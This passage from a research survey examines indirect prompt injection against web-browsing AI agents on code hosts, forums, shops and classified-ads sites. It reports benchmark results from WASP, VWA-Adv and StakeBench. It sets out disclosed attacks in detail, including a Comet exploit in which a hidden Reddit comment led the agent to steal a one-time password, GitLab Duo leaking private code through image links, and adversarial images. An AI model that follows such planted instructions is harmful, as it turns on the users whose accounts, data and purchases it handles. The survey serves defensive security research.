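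The warning roughly halved GPT-4o's intermediate rate but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's.

Evtimov and colleagues also tested an OpenAI defence called the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to give the lowest priority to text returned by its tools, and they delivered every web page as tool output. The attacks still diverted GPT-4o-mini in 53.6% of runs, although none reached the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the highest rates in the study. Attacks diverted it in 85.7% of runs and reached the attacker's goal in 16.7%. Moving the description of the agent's tools from the system message to a developer message lowered these rates to 58.3% and 15.5%. Across all the main tests, attacks diverted the agent in 16.7% to 85.7% of runs and reached the attacker's goal in 0% to 16.7%.

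Links diverted most agents more often than plain text did, but they did not always help the attacker complete the attack. Without the warning, links diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 81.0% of runs but never achieved the attacker's goal, while plain text diverted it in only 26.2% and achieved the goal in 7.1%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, could not always see the full address and so missed part of the instruction. Removing links from strangers' posts would probably reduce diversions much more than completed attacks.

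WASP describes the low end-to-end attack success rates as "security through incompetence". Even without injections, the tested agent configurations completed only 2% to 21% of ordinary WebArena tasks on the same two sites. In one GitLab run, the injection sent GPT-4o to the user's profile settings, but the agent then tried to return to its original task and could not find the issue again, so it completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's.

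### Results from 2026

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same 84 cases on newer models, with separate figures for the two sites. Some of the agents tested could use only a browser, while others could also call the site's programming interface (API), which returns selected data without loading a full page.

| Model | Access | GitLab, intermediate / end-to-end | Forum, intermediate / end-to-end |
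|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser only | 0.0% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser and API | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Browser only | 4.2% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Browser and API | 6.2% / 0.0% | 52.8% / 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Browser only | 46.0% / 0.0% | 50.0% / 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Browser and API | 2.1% / 0.0% | 36.1% / 5.6% |

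The only completed attacks were on the forum, where 5.6% corresponds to two of 36 runs. DeepSeek's browser-only rate on GitLab does not match a whole number of runs out of 48, so it may have been calculated from a slightly different total.

Chow and colleagues report an overall "attack success rate" of 25.5% for browser-only agents, but that figure is the average of the six intermediate rates for those agents, and the agents' average end-to-end rate was zero.

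Where the rates differed, the forum attacks diverted agents more often than the GitLab attacks did. The two sites also have different user tasks and attacker goals, so this does not prove that a forum post is a more dangerous placement than an issue. For example, an instruction to post a comment might seem more plausible to an agent than one to delete a project.

The API results depend partly on what the agent reads. DeepSeek's intermediate rate on GitLab fell from 46.0% to 2.1% when it could use the API. Chow and colleagues attribute such drops to the agent seeing less content through the API, since it can comment on an issue without loading the whole page. An attacker could write to the issue just as easily in both tests, but the injection had fewer chances to reach the model. Gemini relied more on its browser even when it had the API, and its rates rose slightly on GitLab and sharply on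 the forum.

Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation for these newer models' end-to-end results. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 45.5% of ordinary GitLab tasks and 47.2% of ordinary forum tasks using only a browser. If its diverted agents had kept pursuing the attacker's goals, some would probably have succeeded. They may have recognised the attack partway through or returned to the user's task, and the 30-step limit on each run could also have stopped some of them.

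The three models are not the strongest available in late 2026, but other benchmarks have also found low attack success rates on recent models. In *ANGLER* (2026), which uses an attacker that adapts to the agent, indirect injections succeeded in 38.9% of attempts against GPT-4o, 2.2% against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and none against GPT-6.1 Sol. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%.

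Saban and WASP both use attacks written by hand. Saban argues that the high success rates in earlier studies came largely from text that researchers had optimised through reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. A low success rate on WASP therefore offers limited reassurance about attackers who can refine an injection over many attempts.

The models may also recognise WASP as a test. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues asked six frontier models to classify the purpose of runs from WASP and three other benchmarks. The models judged more than half of the runs on each benchmark to be evaluations. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, WASP will make them look safer than they would be on a real code host.

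### Adjusting the effort and the task

Seip and colleagues argue that WASP doesn't separate an agent's resistance to an attack from the effort the attack requires. Adding a thumbs-up takes a step or two, while some of the attacker's goals require many steps across several pages. An agent could fail to complete the attack because it was too much work.

Their adaptation has 42 tasks, 22 on GitLab and 20 on the forum. They divided the attacker's goals into those the agent could complete on the current page, those one page away and those that needed several moves. They also added a very easy GitLab goal, which only requires the agent to open the attacker's website. On each site, one task hides the injection in a stranger's comment among harmless replies. This assumes less attacker control than letting the attacker write the whole issue, but one task per site is too few to measure the effect of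 moving the injection into a comment.

Most of these attacks failed, even with easier goals. Of the 42 attacks, 3 succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna without additional defences, and 2 succeeded against one using Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, when Seip and colleagues gave it three attempts at each.

Attacks worked much better when they supplied information that the user's task needed. Seip and colleagues wrote 78 such tasks for GitLab, the forum and email. In the ten GitLab tasks, the attacker opens an issue from an account whose name resembles a trusted person's and tries to replace a value, such as a teammate's username or the version of a software package. If the attack succeeds, the agent performs the kind of action its user requested, but with the attacker's value. Across all 78 tasks, these attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against Qwen, where one success in three attempts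 was enough, and 38.5% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, with a single attempt per task. The main results do not include a separate rate for GitLab.

WASP's user tasks do not depend on the issue's contents, so an agent can safely ignore everything the attacker wrote. But if a maintainer asks an agent to update a package to the version given in an issue, the agent has to read the issue to do the task. An outsider could open the issue in either kind of test.

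This difference also affects defences. Chow and colleagues built an agent, Baya, that writes a fixed program for the user's task before it reads any live page. An injection cannot add actions to that program, and none of WASP's attacks diverted Baya on either site. The researchers exclude attacks that only change the result of the requested task. A false package version could be one of these, because installing a package was already part of the plan.

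### Disclosed attacks on real code hosts

In May 2025, the software security company Legit Security disclosed attacks on GitLab Duo, the AI assistant built into GitLab. In a summary of press coverage, the supplier-security company Rankiteo (2025) lists the affected fields as comments, source code, merge request descriptions and commit messages in public repositories. WASP's standard injections use none of these fields. An outsider can write all four on a public project that accepts contributions, but can put source code only in their own repository or in a proposed change.

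Researchers at Legit Security could make GitLab Duo suggest malicious code, describe a dangerous merge request as safe or present a malicious link as trustworthy. In one demonstration, they hid the instruction in source code, disguised with Unicode characters inside a web address, where a reviewer could easily have overlooked it.

The most serious attack leaked private code. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (Willison, 2025) describes an injection that told Duo to use a tool to read a merge request from another project. Duo could include the private text in the address of a Markdown image, and the victim's browser would send that address to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. The attacker needed no access to the private project because Duo had the user's access. Rankiteo reports that GitLab fixed a related flaw that let Duo's answers include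 the attacker's HTML.

The Duo disclosure confirms that injections can realistically be planted in merge requests and commits, which benchmarks that test only issue descriptions leave out. It does not show how often a browser agent would follow the same instructions, because Duo is not a browser agent. Duo receives code and comments through GitLab's own tools and may read text that a browser agent would never open.

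*GitInject* (2026) covers a similar risk on GitHub, where developers use AI agents in the automated pipelines that test and publish code. The agents read issue descriptions, pull request descriptions from outside contributors and comments in other people's software packages. They may also have a token for the repository and permission to run commands. A pipeline can start automatically when someone opens an issue or pull request, so the attacker does not always have to wait for a maintainer to send an agent to the page.

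Resistance to attacks in a browser may not carry over to agents that work directly with code. Saban also attacked coding agents through "skills", sets of instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. The models that had resisted all 140 browser attacks followed some of these planted skills in up to 100% of tests. An outsider can publish a malicious skill in their own repository, but can get it into someone else's only if a member merges it.

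## Forums: posts, replies, profiles and private messages

Almost anyone can post on a public forum, but not every post gets read. On Reddit, filters and moderators can remove a post, and votes affect how high it appears. WebArena's forum clone has the same basic fields as Reddit but almost none of this activity, so an injection that would soon be removed or buried in a busy community can stay visible in the clone indefinitely.

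The clone runs on Postmill, which its project page describes as a link aggregator with voting and threaded comments. Members post links, text or images in communities for particular topics.

### Fields and roles in Postmill

| Field | Who can write it | Where an agent would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Post title | Any member | The community's list of posts, and the thread |
| Post text, link or image | Any member | Mainly the thread |
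| Reply | Any member | The thread, and the author's profile |
| Username | The account's holder | Beside everything the account posts |
| Biography | The account's holder, possibly not while the account is new | The profile page |
| Private message | Members, subject to the site's settings | The recipient's inbox |
| Community description and sidebar | The community's moderators, and administrators | Pages throughout the community |
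| Community stylesheet | Moderators or administrators, depending on the site | No text of its own, but it changes how the community's pages look |
| Wiki page | Depends on the site's settings | The forum's wiki |

Posts and replies are the clearest user-writable fields. Zhou and colleagues give two sample tasks in which the agent posts to the forum, and a third in which it creates a Reddit account to match the user's GitLab account. If the clone accepts new registrations, as the third task implies, a researcher can create the attacker's account through the sign-up form and check what new users are allowed to do.

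A post's title has the widest reach of these fields because an agent can read it in a list without opening the thread. But titles are short, and Reddit does not let authors change them after posting. In a link post, the linked page is a second place to plant an injection. An attacker who owns that page can put anything on it, but the agent has to follow the link to read it.

New accounts on a Postmill forum may be unable to edit their biographies. Postmill's creator, Emma, proposed this restriction in *don't allow fresh users to edit biographies* (2020). A researcher can check whether a particular copy enforces it by registering an account and trying to edit its biography. If the copy does, an attacker needs an older account. As on a code host, few tasks would lead an agent to a biography.

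Private messages don't compete for votes because they go straight to the recipient's inbox. But each one reaches only one person, and the agent will read it only if its task involves checking messages. WASP's phishing goal, in which the hijacked agent sends a private message, shows only that the agent's own established account can send one. Corn Flour, in *Added site settings for preventing unwhitelisted user messages* (2022), proposed letting a Postmill site block messages from accounts it hadn't approved. With that setting on, a stranger could not plant an injection in a user's inbox.

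The same distinction applies to the database command that marks a forum account as trusted. The command is reasonable for the agent, which represents a long-standing member, but not for an attacker who is supposed to be a newcomer.

### What the Markdown filter allows

The change history of Postmill's *AppExtension.php*, part of the software's Markdown code, mentions CommonMark, a standard version of Markdown, and HTMLPurifier, a filter that keeps approved HTML and removes the rest, including scripts.

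An attacker can therefore expect a forum to keep ordinary sentences and links and remove working code. WASP's link injections need only text and links. Less common formatting is harder to predict, since each site can choose which HTML to approve. A researcher can test coloured text, or an image loaded from another server, by submitting it through the reply form and inspecting the resulting page.

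Writing text directly to the database may give a different result from posting it through the forum. If the forum stores text as typed and filters it each time someone opens the page, the planted text is filtered too. If the forum filters text before storing it, writing to the database skips the filter and could leave formatting on the page that no member could have posted.

### Moderators, stylesheets and the wiki

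A sidebar is a powerful place for an injection because it appears beside many threads, so an agent could read the injection whichever post its user had asked about. But only the people who run the community can edit the sidebar, so a new member could not plant an injection there.

Postmill has moderators for individual communities as well as administrators for the whole site. Its *ForumController.php* includes a 2017 change to how the software adds moderators. A sidebar written by a community's moderators is therefore hosted-party content. An injection in the sidebar of a large existing community represents an attack by a malicious moderator or someone who has taken over a moderator's account.

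An outsider could instead start a community and write its sidebar. GitLab's list of Postmill's branches includes a February 2017 change that makes the software check whether a user has permission to create a forum, so some sites may not let newcomers create one. Reddit also requires an account to have some history before it can create a community. Even if the attacker has permission, a new community starts with no readers, as does a README in the attacker's own repository.

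In 2017, Postmill added custom stylesheets to *Forum.php*, the file that defines a community. A stylesheet sets colours and sizes, and it can also hide parts of a page or insert short pieces of text around existing elements. Whoever writes it could hide other people's posts or make an ordinary reply look like an official notice. A test that changes a community's styling therefore gives its attacker at least a moderator's powers, even if the injection itself is in a reply.

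Postmill also has its own wiki, separate from WebArena's copy of Wikipedia. The wiki dates from 2017 or earlier, since *Update messages.el.yml to add wiki, 'subscribed' text* (ziq, 2017) added its labels to the Greek translation. A forum's wiki might hold its rules or answers to common questions, which an agent could reasonably consult before posting. Whether a stranger could plant an injection there depends on the site's editing rules. On Reddit, each community's moderators decide who can edit its wiki. The simplest way to test this in the clone is to try an edit from a new account.

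### What Reddit adds

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities and can remove posts and replies. They can also set up AutoModerator, a tool that removes new contributions or holds them for review according to rules the moderators choose. These rules are commonly based on the account's age, its karma (points that mostly come from other members' votes), particular phrases and links to particular sites. Reddit also has its own spam filters. Moderators often keep their thresholds private so that spammers cannot aim just above them.

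These rules make an attack slower and harder but rarely impossible. An attacker can register an account, wait a few months and collect karma with harmless comments. A study can therefore treat a reply on Reddit as user-writable, but it should describe the account the attacker would need, because any registered user can reply on the clone but perhaps not in the community it imitates.

Removal after publication is harder to represent. A reply that moderators delete after an hour is still dangerous to an agent that arrives before then. In the clone, the reply is there for every run, so the measured success rate applies only to agents that arrive while the injection is still up, and it doesn't measure how long that would be. People will probably report text that looks strange quickly, which gives attackers a reason to hide it or make it resemble a normal comment.

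Postmill has moderators and votes too, so the main thing the clone lacks is people. None of its imported users will read a new post, vote on it or report it, even if a researcher turns on every restriction in the software.

This matters less if the clone represents a different kind of site, such as a small independent forum that runs Postmill with its default settings and has one moderator who checks it at weekends. The clone's behaviour would then be fairly good evidence of what an attacker could do. If the clone represents Reddit, the study should specify which community it represents.

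### Author, time, votes and position

Two injections with the same wording can require very different things of the attacker if one is an unnoticed reply from a new account and the other is the top comment in a popular thread, apparently from a respected member. A description of a forum placement therefore has to include four details besides the text and the field.

| Detail | What a newcomer could normally produce | What a value set by hand might assume |
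|---|---|---|
| Author | An account with little history | Control of a well-known member's or moderator's account |
| Time | Any time between the start of the thread and the agent's visit | A reply in a closed thread, or one older than the post it answers |
| Votes | One point, from the author's own vote | Hundreds of members approving of the injection |
| Position | Wherever the forum's sorting puts the reply | The top of the thread, without the votes or timing needed to get there |

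Researchers who seed a reply through the database have to attach it to an account. Using an imported account can make the attack less realistic, because many of these accounts have long posting histories. An agent that looks at the profile could find years of sensible comments, which an attacker could supply only by taking over or buying an old account. Registering a new account avoids this problem. An attacker can also start a thread and then reply in it, which makes the injection look like a follow-up from the person who asked the question.

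WebArena dates from 2023, so its imported threads are now at least three years old. Reddit lets communities close old posts to new comments, and where they do, nobody could reply to such a thread today. Backdating the reply to the week of the original discussion avoids this problem, but assumes that nobody has removed the injection in the years since. Starting a new thread avoids both problems. A reply's date can also change its position, since forums can sort by newest first.

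**Votes.** A comment that openly gives orders to AI agents is unlikely to have a high score, because a high score usually means that many people read the comment and liked it. An attacker could vote from many accounts, but Reddit prohibits this and tries to detect it. Editing is easier. Reddit lets authors change the text of their comments, so an attacker could write a helpful answer, wait for it to collect votes and then insert the injection. A researcher can therefore justify testing an injection in a popular comment, provided that the seeded version carries any "edited" mark the site would display.

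Setting a score directly can also fail, because the next vote may reset it. Grinstead saw a score above 13,000 drop to 1 after one more vote, apparently because the clone imported the totals without the individual votes behind them. If a researcher sets an injection's score to 500 without adding votes, the agent's own upvote might send it to the bottom of the thread. This could easily happen during a test, since upvoting a post is one of WASP's two forum tasks.

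An agent may read only the beginning of a long thread. At most 48 replies of 80 tokens each would fit within the 3,840-token limit that Koh and colleagues used, and fewer once the menus and original post are included. An agent with this limit would not see an injection in the sixtieth reply unless it scrolled down or opened another page.

Attackers do not always need votes to place an injection near the top of a thread. On a threaded forum, a reply to the highest-ranked comment appears beneath it, above comments with far more votes. Attackers could also post in a thread with only two or three replies, although fewer agents are likely to visit it.

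Some automated attacks search for prominent positions. Syros and colleagues run the agent on its normal task, then rank the page elements it encountered by how noticeable and exploitable they are. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the most noticeable element on a forum may be a comment that reached its position over several days, and an attacker's new comment would start somewhere else. To find a realistic position, the researcher can post from an ordinary account, let the software sort the thread and record where the comment appears.

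WASP (Evtimov et al.) avoids most of these complications by sending the agent directly to the attacker's own post, where the score and the order of replies hardly matter.

### The Comet attack through a Reddit comment

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, using a comment under a Reddit post. Brave was developing a similar assistant and found the flaw while comparing its design with others.

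The comment's instructions were behind a spoiler tag, a normal Reddit feature that covers text until a reader clicks on it. A person looking at the thread would not see them. Comet's assistant read them anyway, because the covered words are still part of the page. When the user clicked the button to summarise the page, the assistant did the following:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
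2. It began a login with that address on a slightly altered version of Perplexity's domain, which caused Perplexity to email a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the password.

The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. After clicking the summary button, the user did nothing further.

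The attacker used the forum both to deliver the instructions and to collect the stolen data. They did not need their own server, because anyone who can open the thread can read a reply. But the agent had to be logged in to a Reddit account that could comment, and a filter that held back the reply could have kept the password from the attacker.

Chaikin and Sahib attribute the flaw to Comet passing part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. They reported it on July 25, and Perplexity introduced a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published the details on August 20. Later testing showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. All of these fixes were to Comet. Reddit's spoiler tag had worked as intended,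 and blocking it would not have stopped an attacker from writing the same instructions in plain view.

The demonstration shows that a reply is a realistic placement, and that a feature available to ordinary members can hide an injection from people. It used one browser and one prepared thread, so it gives no success rate. It also does not show how long the comment would have lasted in a busy community, or whether it would have been high enough in a long thread to fall within the part of the page Comet read.

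Anyone who recreates the attack in WebArena's forum should first check that the clone's version of Postmill supports spoiler tags, which are not part of the CommonMark standard. Without that support, the text meant to be hidden would be visible, and a researcher who hid it by editing the page would be using a placement available only to experimenters.

Text can also be hidden in images. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) disclosed that Comet could also be attacked with text that a person would not notice in a screenshot, and mentioned that a Reddit comment could be enough to attack an AI browser. A Markdown filter does not examine the words inside a picture, so a member who can post images could get such text past it. Sites often shrink and compress uploaded images, which could destroy very faint lettering, so a researcher should upload the image through the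 posting form and test the agent on the copy that the forum displays.

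## Shops and classified ads: reviews, listings and product images

Forum members write almost everything an agent reads there. On a shop's product page, customers write only the reviews, while the merchant or a seller supplies the title, description and pictures. On a classified-ads site, the person selling an item writes the whole listing from an ordinary account.

WebArena's shop is harder to classify than its forum. It runs on Magento, which in its standard form serves a single merchant, but its products come from Amazon, where many independent sellers write product pages. An injection in a product description could therefore be realistic on Amazon even though no outsider could add one to the clone.

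### What customers can write in Magento

Adobe, which owns Magento, says in the manual page *Product reviews* that customers can review any product in the catalogue. By default they don't need an account, though a merchant can require one. The page doesn't mention any requirement to have bought the product.

A review has a title, a nickname, text and star ratings, which by default cover quality, price and value. Reviewers choose their own nicknames, so an attacker could try to pass as the shop's support team. The review fields in Adobe's *Product settings* do not include a picture, so an attacker who wants to use an image has to place it somewhere other than a review.

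| Field | Who can write it in a standard Magento shop | Who can write it on a marketplace such as Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Review title, text and stars | Customers, and guests by default, subject to approval | Customers who meet the site's conditions |
| Reviewer's name | The reviewer, though staff can change it | The reviewer |
| Average rating | Nobody directly, since the shop calculates it | Nobody directly |
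| Product title and description | The shop's staff | The seller or the brand's owner |
| Product images | The shop's staff | The seller or the brand's owner; customers can add photos to reviews |
| Comments on an order | The shop's staff, who can show them to the customer | Buyer and seller, through messages |
| Customer's name and address | The customer | The customer |

### Reviews wait for approval

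Adobe's *Moderate product reviews* explains that each new Magento review is "Pending" until staff approve or reject it, and that shoppers see only approved reviews. Staff can change the rating, nickname and title before publishing. They can also update many reviews at once, so a busy employee could approve a whole page of them without reading each one.

Adobe's archived manual for Magento 2.3 already described the same approval step in *Moderate Reviews* and the same default for guests in *Enable Magento Product Reviews*. The current manual describes two settings for reviews, one that turns them on and one that lets guests write them, and neither removes the approval step. A merchant who wanted reviews to appear immediately would probably need an extension or an outside review service. In a standard Magento shop, Eve's review of the bow would therefore wait for an employee to approve it.

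Whoever built a particular clone may have changed these settings. The imported Amazon reviews don't show whether this happened, because the import could have marked them all as approved. To check, a researcher can submit a harmless review as a guest, open the product page in another browser, and look for the review in the back office's list of pending reviews. This takes a few minutes and shows whether guests can submit reviews and whether reviews need approval before they appear.

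Requiring approval makes it harder to plant an injection in a review, but people other than the experimenter could still do it. An employee would probably reject a review that openly gives orders to AI agents, but might approve one that recommends a rival product or warns about delivery problems. An attacker may not be able to add the injection by editing the review later, as they could on a code host or forum. Adobe describes an account page where Magento customers can view their approved reviews, but it doesn't describe a way to edit them.

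### One merchant with a marketplace's products

Zhou and colleagues name Amazon and eBay, which both let outside sellers list products, as examples of the kind of site their shop represents. Standard Magento has customer and staff accounts but no seller accounts, and staff edit product descriptions in the administration pages. All the clone's products therefore belong to one merchant, regardless of who sold them on Amazon.

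If the clone represents a marketplace, an injection in a listing description is hosted-party content. The researcher can add it through the administration pages, as long as the study describes the attacker as a seller and the marketplace would accept the text.

The marketplace also affects which products the attacker can use. On eBay, each seller writes their own listing. On Amazon, several sellers can offer the same item through one shared page, and a new seller may have no control over its text, especially if the owner has registered the brand. The new seller could create a page for a new product, but it would start without reviews or sales. Planting an injection in the description of a well-known brand's bestseller on Amazon would therefore require much more than a seller account.

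The clone could instead represent an independent shop that runs Magento. An injection in a product description would then come from an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account. It could also come from a supplier, since some merchants import their suppliers' descriptions without reading them closely.

Outsiders can post reviews on both Amazon and a standard Magento shop, where guests can do so without spending anything. Amazon's American site has required reviewers to have spent at least $50 there in the past year, and it screens reviews before publishing them. Magento normally lists the newest reviews first, so a newly planted one appears at the top, whereas Amazon's default order favours reviews that other customers found helpful. An agent that reads only the first few reviews could see the injection in the Magento clone and miss it on Amazon.

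### Text that customers write and staff read

When reviews need approval, staff see any injection in them before shoppers can. An agent that checks new reviews for the shop's owner has to read the pending ones, including any from guests without an account. In WebArena's back office, that agent has the owner's full access to the catalogue, and an outsider can reach it with almost no effort.

Some WebArena tasks involve moderating reviews. Zhou and colleagues give the example of deleting the reviews from "the scammer Yoke", and the benchmark's task list also includes approving positive reviews and deleting pending negative ones. If an injection in an attacker's review got the agent to approve that review, the injection would appear on the product page, where shoppers' agents could read it.

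Testing that whole sequence requires both agents to use the same shop. WebArena's shop and back office have different catalogues, so a review submitted in the shop does not appear in the back office's queue. A researcher could use the shop's own administration pages instead.

Besides reviews, staff see other text that customers type, including names, delivery addresses and, for some products, an engraving or another personal detail. Magento's dashboard also shows recent and popular search terms, so a visitor can put a short phrase in front of the owner by searching for it. Snyk's *magento* (2026), an automated security check of an add-on that lets agents read shop data, includes a medium-risk warning about text written by outsiders in order and customer records.

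In Magento, staff write order comments in the back office, though the name suggests a note from the customer. Staff can choose to show these comments to the buyer. The standard checkout has no comment box for customers, although merchants can add one or switch on gift messages. Researchers who plant an injection in a customer's order note should specify which of these features the shop uses.

### Listings on the classified-ads site

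Koh and colleagues modelled their classified-ads site on Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace. It runs on OSClass, which also powers real sites, and lets users post listings, comment on them, and leave reviews and ratings. Anyone who can post a listing controls its title, description, price and photos. An ordinary user can therefore plant an injection in a listing's description, whereas doing so in the shop clone requires an administrator's account.

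The attacker can also write the listing to match a likely search. A listing for a cheap bicycle in the right town and category will appear in many bicycle searches, and the low price gives an agent a reason to open it. A forum reply gets similar attention only if users upvote it or the attacker posts it in a busy thread.

Injections are less realistic in comments than in listings. Craigslist has no public comments under its ads, so buyers contact the seller privately. The clone does allow comments, so an attacker could plant an injection under someone else's listing there but not on Craigslist. Such a test could still represent a classified-ads site with public questions and answers.

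Operators of OSClass sites can require registration, hold listings or comments for approval, and make users wait between posts. Craigslist charges for ads in some categories, removes old ads automatically, and lets readers flag suspicious ones. These measures don't rule out a malicious listing, but flagging could get it removed sooner. In a clone where nobody else posts, a new listing can stay at the top of the newest-first results for the whole experiment.

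### VWA-Adv: attacks through one text or image

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) introduced VWA-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks that use the classified-ads clone as well as VisualWebArena's shop and forum. Wu, Shah and colleagues assume that the attacker is a legitimate user of the site who can change only their own content. Depending on the version, the attacker either adds a single piece of text or alters a single image.

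The attacker could change each colour value in the image by at most 16 steps on the usual 256-step scale, which people would be unlikely to notice. The altered picture filled only about 5% of the screenshot that the agent received.

Wu and colleagues built each task in four steps:

1. They chose a VisualWebArena task that a strong agent could complete without interference.
2. They picked at random a text or image that this agent had encountered along the way, and gave the attacker control of it.
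3. They wrote a goal for the attacker and a script to check whether the agent had achieved it.
4. They started the attacked agent on the page with the chosen text or image.

Some goals were to mislead the agent about details of an item, such as its colour, price or seller's email address. Others were to change what the agent did, such as making it add the item to the shopping cart or leave a particular kind of comment.

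The highest success rate was 67%, against an agent that used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. GPT-4o, its successor, was more resistant:

| What the attacker changed | How the GPT-4o agent handled images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Read the screenshot along with the page text | 40% |
| Image | Received captions from a separate open-weight model | 31% |
| Image | Wrote its own captions | 19% |
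| Image | Used the screenshot without captions | 10% |

The separate captioning model was a serious weakness. Its weights were public, so the attacker could calculate which pixel changes would make it produce a chosen sentence. The attacker's message appeared in 92% of the resulting captions, which the main model then read as text. For the other two kinds of agent, the attacker tuned the image against publicly available models and relied on the effect carrying over to GPT-4o, which worked less often.

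With captions from the open-weight model, adding an evaluator to review each of the agent's attempts lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the evaluator saw clean captions. The rate rose to 36% when the altered image also misled the evaluator.

The limit on the attacker fits the classified-ads site well, because sellers there choose the photos. On the shop clone, adding a product image requires an administrator's account, so the same test represents an attack by a marketplace seller. A site's image processing could still spoil the altered pixels, as it could faint lettering in a forum image, but Wu and colleagues found that resizing the image barely affected one of their attacks.

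The placement assumed that the attacker had ordinary access and also owned something on the agent's path. The agent always started with that item in view. Wu and colleagues chose this starting point because different agents take different routes. As in WASP, the success rates therefore apply only to agents that have already reached the attack. Most agents would never open one particular listing among 65,955.

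Later benchmarks changed several of these choices. WASP still assumed an attacker with an ordinary account, but it added more damaging goals and counted diverted agents separately from completed attacks. Syros and colleagues automated the search for where to place an injection. Current models can also read screenshots directly, so many agents no longer need the separate captioning model behind the highest image results.

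### StakeBench: attacks through product reviews

StakeBench, released in June 2026, also uses WebArena's shop and tests agents that anyone can install. The accompanying paper, *Who Pays the Price*, groups attacks by whether they harm the user, a seller or the shopping platform. The attacker might want the agent to buy the wrong product, post a damaging review or get stuck moving between product pages.

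The benchmark applies 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, for 264 cases. Thirteen templates are indirect and put the injection in the shop's content. The other nine put the attacker's instruction directly in the user's request, which no outside attacker could do, and serve only as a reference. Each case was run three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 runs, of which 1,872 were indirect.

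| Agent | Model | Indirect attack success rate | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

These rates are end-to-end, since an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. GPT-5 judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers on attack success in 90.66% of a large sample. The reference attacks, which had direct access to the user's request, succeeded 76.85% to 92.28% of the time. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

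#### Whether the attacker's access is realistic

*Who Pays the Price* limits its attacker to reviews, ratings and sellers' product details, and rules out pop-ups and new page elements. It argues that these limits match what reviewers and sellers can do on a real site.

Sellers can edit product details on a real marketplace, but on the clone this requires an administrator's account. This doesn't affect the main results, because all 13 indirect templates put the injection in reviews, including one that repeats the same review across a chain of products. The success rates therefore apply to malicious reviewers and provide no evidence about malicious sellers.

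The argument is weaker on approval. Under StakeBench's instructions, users run a script that inserts the reviews, with a nickname and title from a settings file, and then check that the text is visible on the product page. A separate command removes the reviews before the next test. In a standard Magento shop, a new review stays hidden until staff approve it, unless the shop's normal process is changed. The paper does not include approval among the attacker's obstacles, so its results are best read as success rates for reviews that have already passed moderation.

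Ratings raise a smaller problem. In the paper's example of an attack on a delivery address, the product page shows five stars before the attack and one star after. Magento averages a product's ratings, so a single one-star review could not bring a five-star product below three. If the stars in the example show this average, the attacker had more influence over it than one review would give.

Approval also affects what the attacker can achieve. In two templates, the attacker tries to make the agent publish the user's personal or order details in a review, and in a third, to make it post a damaging review of a seller's product. With Magento's standard settings, shoppers would not see these reviews unless staff approved them. In the Comet attack on Reddit, by contrast, anyone could read the agent's reply as soon as it appeared.

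Even if every success with these three templates were counted as a failure, the four agents' attack success rates would still be high, at 38.5% to 56.4%.

#### What the user asked the agent to do

The results vary greatly between goals, although every injection is in a review:

| Attacker's goal | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
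| Bias the agent's recommendation | 100.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Buy a product the attacker prefers | 83.3% | 63.9% | 100.0% | 63.9% |
| Cancel a purchase over a false safety claim | 97.2% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 63.9% |
| Change the delivery address, first template | 0.0% | 83.3% | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| Change the delivery address, second template | 16.7% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Publish the user's personal details | 0.0% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 27.8% |

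The GPT-5 agents usually accepted a review's product advice but never published the user's details. In many cases, the user had told the agent to take such advice. The agent was instructed to consult recent reviews, and in some tasks it could buy a different product or cancel the purchase if the reviews gave it a reason. A dishonest review could mislead a human shopper in the same way. The high success rate of attacks that give product advice is evidence that agents trust reviews too much, but weaker evidence that they would obey a stranger's orders on unrelated matters.

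For one template that tries to change the purchase, the attack's success depended partly on the user's wording, which a reviewer can't control. The attack succeeded 77.78% of the time with the full request, 65.97% without the permission to complete a transaction, and 61.11% without the time-sensitive background.

The attacker controls which product to promote. When the injection promoted a product in the category the user wanted, it succeeded in 70.83% of BrowserUse runs and 79.17% of NanoBrowser runs. For a product in another category, the rates were 30.56% and 27.78%. An attacker can realistically get this advantage, because anyone reviewing a coffee maker can guess that readers are shopping for one.

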